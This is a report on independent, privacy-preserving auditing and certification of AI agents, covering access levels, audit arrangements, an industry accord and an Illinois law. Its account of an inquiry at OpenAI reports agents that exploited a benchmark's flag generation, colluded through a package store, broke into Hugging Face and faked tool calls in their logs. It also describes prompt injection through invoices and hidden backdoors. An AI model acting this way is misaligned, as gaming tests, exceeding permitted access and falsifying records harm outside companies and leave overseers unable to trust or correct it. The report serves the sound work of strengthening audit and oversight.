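# Independent, privacy-preserving auditing and proactive certification of AI agents

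## What auditing an AI agent involves and which secrets stand in the way

An AI agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools and takes actions with little human review of each step. Companies use agents to write software, run office processes and deal with customers. Auditing an agent means examining it against stated criteria, usually so that outsiders can rely on its developer's claims about it. Secrecy makes this difficult because developers guard their models and instructions, an agent's records contain other people's data, and auditors have their own reasons to hide their tests. Privacy-preserving auditing checks claims about an agent without revealing these secrets. Certification is proactive when it happens before deployment, or at least before any harm.

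Definitions of "agent" differ on borderline systems. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) starts from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which covers anything automated that senses and responds to its surroundings and pursues goals, and treats agency as a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues products, so it sets a cutoff. It includes systems that work with little oversight, can make at least three tool calls on their own, can change things on a computer as well as read them, and can handle loosely specified tasks.

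Suppose a manufacturer buys a procurement agent and connects it to its own systems, which makes the manufacturer the deployer. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and releases payments. Its developer claims that the agent does not leak supplier data, stays within its spending limit and does not favour the developer's business partners. Suppliers have an interest in the claims about leaks and favouritism, and the manufacturer's bank or insurer has an interest in the one about spending, but none of them can inspect the product. Ghanem and Al-Bander analyse a similar agent, which compares purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts and flags mismatches. Two of the faults they consider would be just as damaging here: a supplier's note with a hidden instruction that makes the agent suppress a warning, and a duplicate invoice with altered payee details.

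### The parts of an agent

Engineers call the software that wraps a model, feeds it instructions and carries out its decisions the harness or scaffold. An audit may have to cover this software, the model inside it and a good deal around both. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, list what an investigator might collect after an incident, from weights and training data to prompts, tool-call records and routing settings. Ghanem and Al-Bander would begin any audit with a signed inventory of the agent's tools, credentials, memory and the systems it acts on, which an outsider can compare with the deployer's access records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add the computing hardware and the way the company governs itself. For the procurement agent, the parts come to roughly this:

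| Part | What it is | Where it bears on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that determine the model's responses | A preference for partners picked up in training |
| System instructions | Standing text that the developer or deployer puts before every task | A line that ranks partners first; a written spending limit |
| Tools and permissions | Connections to the inbox, order database and payment system, with the credentials for each | A spending limit that the payment system enforces; leaks by email |
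| Memory | What the agent carries from one task to the next, and the documents it looks up | One supplier's prices turning up in dealings with another |
| Hosting | The machines the agent runs on and the company that operates them | Who else can read supplier data; which version is running |
| Logs | Records of prompts, tool calls and payments | Evidence on all three claims, provided nobody has altered it |
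| The organisation | The people who can change any of the above, and their rules for doing so | Whether a claim that held last month still holds |

Testing the model alone tells an auditor little about the agent, because two agents can use the same model, with identical test scores, and enforce the spending limit differently. If the limit is only a sentence in the system instructions, a cleverly worded invoice may cause the model to exceed it. If the payment system rejects any transfer above the limit, the model's behavior matters much less, though the model might still split one large payment into several small ones.

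Experiments support the same conclusion. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness in 128 sandboxed workflows. The ranking of models by safety could change substantially from one harness to another, and a high rate of completed tasks could hide unsafe steps. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with the research agents built around them, and reports that safety behaviour can change even when the weights stay the same and skill at scientific questions does not uniformly decline. It is unknown which parts of the harness cause the change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares the same six models answering directly and through three scaffolds, but each scaffold brings its own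 internal prompts, so the comparison can only attribute an effect to the scaffold and its prompts together. An auditor therefore has no correction to apply to a model's score to allow for its harness, and has to test the assembled agent.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when a finding that is correct for one part of a system is wrongly applied to the whole. A new tool, a looser filter or a changed routing rule can alter a system's behaviour even when the model stays the same. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out when a scaffold chains many steps together. The error can also lead auditors to overstate risk, since tight controls may keep a system low-risk even if its model has worrying tendencies.

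Published documentation rarely covers the assembled agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025, four had safety documents specific to the agent, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. When business customers build their own agents on a platform, the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so neither can vouch for the finished agent. The researchers' index leaves out agents made for a single domain, such as a procurement agent. It does include the enterprise platforms on which a company might build one, and these had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields blank.

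### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give others assurance. Feeding the procurement agent a thousand test invoices is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when the auditor combines the results with payment logs and access settings to judge, against a standard set beforehand, whether the agent stays within its limit.

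Certification is a formal statement, valid for a set scope and time, that a system, organisation or auditor meets a published standard. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification. It distinguishes voluntary certification, which helps buyers navigate the market, from mandatory certification before release, which amounts to a licence. In accreditation, a recognised body confirms that an auditor or certifier is competent. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI companies.

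Audits also differ by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer examines its supplier, as the manufacturer might before buying the procurement agent. In a third-party audit, an organisation that neither built nor runs the system examines it. The developer may still appoint and pay that organisation, and Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that most third-party audits of algorithms work this way. Whether this compromises the audit is disputed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call a hired auditor "external" and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the audited organisation did not engage.

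### How much the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access sees only the system's answers. Grey-box access also shows some of the internals, and white-box access shows the whole system. The argument that the level of access determines an audit's value goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* borrowed the three terms from software testing, at a time when outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box.

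With black-box access, an auditor can send the procurement agent invoices and watch what it does. This can show that a fault exists but not that there is none, because the auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose the agent favours a partner only when an invoice contains an unusual combination of details, which happens in one invoice out of 10,000. An auditor who draws 1,000 test invoices at random will miss the fault with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. A skilled tester does better than random draws, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off. A black-box auditor also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, since the explanations that language models give tend not to match how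 they reached the decision.

Grey-box access might include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. With these, an auditor can estimate how often an answer comes up without asking the same question repeatedly. However, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator can also use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

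White-box access gives the auditor weights, activations (the model's internal state as it works) and gradients, which show how a small change to the input shifts the output. The auditor can use gradients to compute an attack instead of guessing at one. Further training can bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed. Internals can also provide a kind of evidence that a model lacks a behaviour which outputs cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a chatbot panders to its user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal state whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is good evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Favouritism among suppliers would be harder to rule out in this way, because the procurement agent must read a supplier's name to pay it. The auditor would have to show that the name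 plays no part in the approval, and the tools for that are still imperfect.

An auditor cannot tell from a model's weights what the payment system permits or who can change the instructions. Casper and colleagues put code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, though other writers often count code and logs as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues rate model access, information about the model and time separately, then combine the first two into three levels. The lowest level gives auditors black-box access and a few disclosures, including the system instructions and the list of tools. Auditors learn the scaffold's architecture only at the highest level, which is a problem when they are auditing an agent. Charnock and colleagues also note that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose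 AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

For deployed agents, "grey-box" has a second meaning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and tool-call records without the weights, which is the access a company has when it runs an agent on someone else's model. They imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can trace the prompts and tool calls, and the model's provider can check whether poisoned training data is to blame. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause, and its conclusion is the least certain of the three. An auditor checking the procurement agent's spending limit would learn more from this kind of grey-box access than from the weights.

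Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The same training data or procedure can produce many different models, so only querying the finished system provides evidence about it. One standard test also works across many products and reveals little confidential information. They concede that such a test shows nothing about the developer's intentions or working practices. Their position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who address what a rigorous audit needs rather than the minimum access for any audit. Black-box access is not enough for detecting faults such as a concealed preference for business partners.

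### Three kinds of secret

Developers have the most familiar reasons to refuse access. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) list what a model's owner may want to hide: weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, architecture and training methods that competitors could copy, datasets, the exact version in use, and the details of safeguards, which would help people bypass them. The law sometimes supports refusal. Cen and Alur quote California's consumer privacy act, whose section on risk assessments does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets.

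Users' and customers' data raise a different problem, because they belong to people who have no part in the audit. The procurement agent's logs hold prices, bank details and contract terms from every supplier. An auditor checking that the agent does not leak this information would want to read the logs, but doing so would expose the information to another outsider.

The auditor's tests are the secret that outsiders most easily overlook. A test loses its value once the developer has seen it, because the questions may end up in training data, deliberately or not, and the developer can raise the score without improving the agent. If the developer of the procurement agent learned that the auditor's invoices all came from a dozen invented suppliers, it could make sure that the agent handled those suppliers' invoices perfectly. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in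 which software recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure, among other signs. They also describe how the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set, because anything sent through a company's own interface might leak.

### The case for mutual privacy

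The March 2025 position paper by Bucknall and colleagues describes the conflict using sets. The model's owner, M, and the evaluator, E, each have a private set (P_M or P_E) of information to keep from the other and a required set (R_M or R_E) of information they need from the other. A privacy problem arises when one side needs information the other wants to hide, so that P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is not empty. When neither intersection is empty, the problem is mutual.

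For the procurement agent, P_M ∩ R_E might contain the system instructions and the training data. The overlap in the other direction is less obvious, because the developer doesn't need the test invoices themselves. It does need assurance that the auditor stays within the agreed bounds and handles confidential material securely, and the easiest way to get it is to watch what the auditor does, including its tests.

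Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice and most proposals protect only the developer. Evaluators usually reach a model through an interface that its owner runs, and have to trust the owner not to record their questions. The safeguards in Casper and colleagues keep the weights on the developer's servers, so the tests have to be run there. One scheme for running auditors' code on private models requires the owner to read and approve the code. Two others use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation on secret data is correct without revealing the data, but they assume that the owner sees the whole audit. An early trial with protected hardware tried to shield both sides, but it handled only benchmark tests and disclosed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Five proposals are too few to show what most proposals do, but Bucknall and colleagues give a persuasive explanation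 for current practice. Outside evaluations are voluntary, so an owner who dislikes the terms can refuse, which leaves the evaluator with little bargaining power.

There are arguments for letting the developer see how its model is being tested. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more access and information would bring much of the same benefit, though evaluators would rediscover some of what the developer already knew. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging the quality of the tests. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping secret only as much as the subject of the test requires.

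Their model has two parties, but the procurement agent involves at least four. The model could treat suppliers' prices and bank details only as information the owner holds, although the suppliers may want to keep them from both the developer and the auditor, and the manufacturer may hold the logs. An arrangement that satisfied both M and E could therefore still expose the suppliers' information.

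## The case for audits arranged by the developer

An outside examination of an advanced AI system usually starts with an invitation from the developer, who chooses the assessor, agrees the questions, decides how much to show and often reviews the report before publication. Critics can object that the developer has an interest in the result. Defenders can answer that the developer also knows the system best, can share secrets under contract, can give assessors access before release, and can fix a fault as soon as somebody finds it.

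The procurement agent's developer might know that last month's update changed how the agent reads scanned invoices, and that two internal tests of the spending limit gave odd results. Outside evaluators would need days to learn this on their own, and they often have only days for the whole audit. The developer can point them straight to the doubtful results.

Secrets are also easier to protect between a developer and a named auditor than between a developer and the public. The developer can check the auditor's security, require confidentiality by contract and sue if the auditor breaches it. The developer can then share instructions, logs and failed tests that it would never publish. If any qualified auditor had a right to the same material, one careless firm could leak a safeguard's design to people who want to defeat it. A contract can also protect the auditor's tests by forbidding the developer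 to keep them, although the auditor has few ways to check that the developer complies.

Timing matters most when a company cannot take a release back. Anyone can copy a model once its weights are public, so OpenAI had to get its tests of gpt-oss-120b right before release. It trained the model further, as an attacker might, to see whether the model could cross the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and misbehaviour of AI systems, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal safety advisory group. An auditor who had to wait for the public release could have criticised the tests, but too late to improve them. The early access came with a deliberately narrow scope and a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's public account.

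Early access to a model does not let an auditor check everything the company later does with it. In June 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About two weeks later, agents running on that model joined an attack on an outside company during an internal test run with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

All these advantages depend on the developer wanting to know what the audit would find. The procurement agent's developer has good reason to commission a hard test of the spending limit, since customers would notice an overspend and leave. It has less reason to commission a hard test of whether the agent favours the developer's business partners, because such favouritism earns the developer money and customers are unlikely to notice.

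### How the companies describe their use of outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member companies use, or are considering using, outside assessors. The paper presents these as current practices and does not set a standard.

Some assessors check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. They may ask whether a test measures the right thing. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about the ability to make a weapon. Or they may review the developer's whole argument, from the evidence to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. Other assessors use their own methods, such as a new set of tasks or an attempt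 to break the safeguards, to see whether they reach the same conclusion as the developer.

The Forum's "third-party assessors" also include outside experts, such as biosecurity specialists, who design tests for the developer's internal use. These experts can greatly improve the tests, but they work as contractors on the developer's own assessment. A company that reports using third-party assessors in this sense has not had anyone check its claims.

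The developer decides when to bring outsiders in and how deeply to involve them. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, and that a model near one might also benefit from independent methods. Assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, with particular protection for weights and training data. This limit makes sense for security, but the developer gets to judge what is necessary. Casper and colleagues also argue that a rigorous audit needs white-box access, which conflicts with the limit.

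The Forum acknowledges weaknesses in this kind of work. Documents describe the system its designers intended, which may differ from the one in operation, and a review of them captures a single moment. Assessors may be unable to rerun a test if the method would reveal company secrets. Few organisations can do the work well, and without technical standards it is hard to compare different assessors' results. The shortage of capable assessors is a reason to leave developers some discretion, because a legal duty to hire an auditor achieves little when hardly anyone can carry out the audit. But the lack of standards makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has chosen a demanding assessor or a lenient one.

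The Forum's account applies only partly to agents like the procurement agent. It covers severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and checks on regulatory compliance. A developer could therefore follow every practice in it without having anyone check whether its agent leaks suppliers' prices.

### The White House accord

The US government adopted a version of the same approach for the largest developers on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI.

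The accord describes four layers of control but gave no dates for them. The companies agreed dates in December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reproduces the list. Set against the four layers, it looks like this:

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Commitment and date |
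|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
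| External auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from the other three layers and oversee the fixes | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

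The accord leaves most features of the external audit to each company. It does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the accord, the auditor should assess whether the company's controls work, but the company designs those controls and can negotiate how many of them the auditor examines. The December list sets a date for hiring an auditor but not for finishing an audit. Each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so it may choose the auditor before it has settled what the auditor will check.

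Executives of audit firms were quick to object. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the assessment firm Schellman, warned that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An assessor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system. It might also have helped design the controls it was judging. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects the public and also protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

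Both executives have a commercial interest. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as Desai's article discloses, and stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring work to established firms. The remedy therefore calls for caution, because rules modelled on financial auditing could favour such firms over research groups like METR, which may understand the models better. The executives' interest does not cast doubt on the gaps themselves, since anyone can see from the accord and the December list that the definitions and the completion date are missing.

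The signatories and the White House have defended the accord in more general terms. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the administration's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". In October the task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

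Auditors' qualifications have not been settled, but the companies agreed in the accord to meet regularly to write standards together. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could supply the missing definitions fairly quickly, and its members would know the technology, but they would also be writing the rules for their own auditors.

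### What an invited inquiry found at OpenAI

An inquiry at OpenAI in 2026 shows how much an audit can yield when the developer invites it. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. Ten days later it agreed to an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August.

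OpenAI controlled all access. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at its offices for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of a message board the agents had improvised, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for more data. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material. It can afford to refuse fees because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

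Nobody could have assembled this record by testing OpenAI's products from outside, and OpenAI was very unlikely to publish it. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. Confidentiality therefore let the investigators base their conclusions on much more evidence than readers can see.

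They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages through an internal store of software packages. Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved as set. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Within hours the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, which gave them the answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found its flag in an unintended way. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to make a cheat appear legitimate. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

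In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked tool calls, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on an agent's logs has to consider that the agent may have altered them.

The public also learned things that were not in OpenAI's own report on the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) credited METR and Redwood with revealing uncomfortable new details about the message board.

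The evidence improved because the investigators pointed out what was missing. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, a method likely to over-represent agents that took part. After METR noted the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript containing each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the board messages, so the check could show that the two records matched but not that both were complete.

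### The limits METR stated

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period they would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI proposed one of the questions, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and METR answered that the benchmark's impossible tasks had pushed agents towards cheating. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's planned fixes and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

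The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for broader investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the central questions as what motives drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. The inquiry covered the agents' reasoning during the attack, but not how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

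The investigators could not run experiments on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. METR could not rule out that the reviewing agents had misled it.

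OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. As a partial safeguard, METR stated at the front whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement in the text, and reported that it had not. METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. It acknowledged that this worry had affected some decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

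One reader on the discussion forum LessWrong wrote that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another thought it limited but "much better than just having a first party report". The second judgement fits the evidence better, because METR published embarrassing findings and got more data from OpenAI when it complained. The first reader is right that OpenAI set the limits, though, and the excluded questions about training, safeguards and fixes are among those a customer would most want answered before trusting OpenAI's agents again.

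## The case for independent auditors with deep confidential access

METR and Redwood could not judge OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes because their agreement with the company excluded both. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits in which the auditor can widen the scope when problems emerge. Qualified outsiders would see whatever non-public information their conclusions depend on, keep it confidential, and publish findings that customers, insurers and governments could rely on.

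In their view, publishing more information would not achieve the same thing, because companies have good reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential and most readers could not interpret them anyway. Companies in other industries already deal with this by showing sensitive material to a few experts, such as financial auditors, prospective buyers, product-testing laboratories and the penetration testers they pay to break into their systems. If an expert examined the procurement agent on similar terms, the manufacturer, its bank and its suppliers could all use the result, though none of them could have examined the agent themselves.

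Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to leave auditing to the developer's own staff: close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts, and a safety team may come under pressure to narrow its tests or approve a product early so it launches on time. Outsiders who work with several companies can also compare them and pass on what works. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This is better evidence for outside testing in general than for deep access, whose benefits researchers have tested in separate experiments.

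Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do the work because they doubt that governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and because they prefer not to concentrate power over AI in one institution. Public authorities would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would gain from such a system, including METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

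The proposal is to audit the whole company. A developer runs many models at once, including unreleased ones, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor may correctly find that the best-known product is safe but miss a riskier one, an error Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the danger, since most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model.

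This focus limits what the proposal offers the buyer of a procurement agent. The proposal covers companies that train the most capable models or significantly extend them, for instance by adding tools, but not companies that only deploy other people's systems. An audit of the manufacturer's own set-up would be separate, and Brundage and colleagues add that it would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

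### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a system, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
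| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Weights and internals of all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
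| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

In an AAL-1 audit of the procurement agent, the auditor could send it invoices, read its reasoning and interview a few key staff, but would have to accept the developer's account of how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, although it includes next-word probabilities, which other writers count as grey-box access.

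At AAL-2 the auditor would rerun some of the developer's tests of the spending limit, switch off every safeguard to see what happened, and read the records of who approved the last release. The auditor would also check that the version under test was the one customers were using. The auditor could then state that it had reproduced the developer's internal tests and confirmed that the developer followed its own release procedure.

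An AAL-3 auditor may look into anything and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor. At AAL-4, auditors assume the company will try to cheat. Several independently selected teams work in parallel, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues took this level from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with a safety agreement.

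They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might be defined, for example, as companies that had built a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year. When they wrote, they regarded AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but guessed that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

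They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. The inquiry at OpenAI that summer went deeper than AAL-1 in one respect, because the investigators read the raw reasoning of internal agents. But it was limited to six days on site and a fixed list of questions, which is well short of AAL-2.

Both of the recommended levels depend on the developer's honesty. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says, and an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving the audit team. Either level would give limited reassurance to a supplier who suspects the procurement agent's developer of deliberately hiding favouritism. Only the two higher levels address that suspicion, and they were not available when the paper appeared. The scheme at least makes this limitation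 explicit. People often believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud when the auditor promised less, and publishing the level of an AI audit could reduce that kind of misunderstanding.

### Contracts, reading rooms and redacted reports

An auditor with this much access could do real damage by leaking. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and every outsider with access gives thieves another target. When companies share an auditor, what it learns at one may also influence its advice to another.

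Under the proposed protections, a contract would specify what the auditor may examine, how the auditor may use and store the information, and when the company may withdraw access. Nondisclosure terms would make the auditor liable for a breach, and a professional body could impose its own sanctions. If the two sides disagreed about a request, an independent mediator would settle it quickly so the company could not stall the audit.

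Physical controls limit how much can leak. Auditors might work in a room at the company's offices or on laptops that the company issues and monitors. The company could show its most sensitive documents to only part of the team, or divide the work so that no auditor sees the whole system. Businesses negotiating a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members may read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse material too sensitive to show anyone and give the auditor a summary. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, and METR's reviewing agents made mistakes on a similar task.

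The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

These measures are practical because they need no new technology, but each still requires one party to trust the other. The developer has to trust the auditor's discretion, since people can remember what they read even if they are banned from taking notes. A lawsuit after a leak may bring compensation, but it cannot restore secrecy, and a small auditor may be unable to pay for the damage. The auditor has to trust that the documents in the reading room are complete. Protected channels for whistleblowers and random sampling of logs make omissions riskier for the company. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

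None of this ensures mutual privacy, because a company that monitors the auditor's laptop can record every test. Brundage and colleagues say the test environment should prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests, but a contract can only forbid the company from doing so. The suppliers whose data is in the logs are not parties to the contract.

### The Illinois audit requirement

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire an independent auditor annually, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may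 not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. These are much the same protections that Brundage and colleagues describe, but the right of access is less clear than theirs. The act refers to "materials" and gives the auditor no express right to test a model or interview staff, although the auditor would find it hard to write the detailed assessment of internal controls that the act requires without doing some of both.

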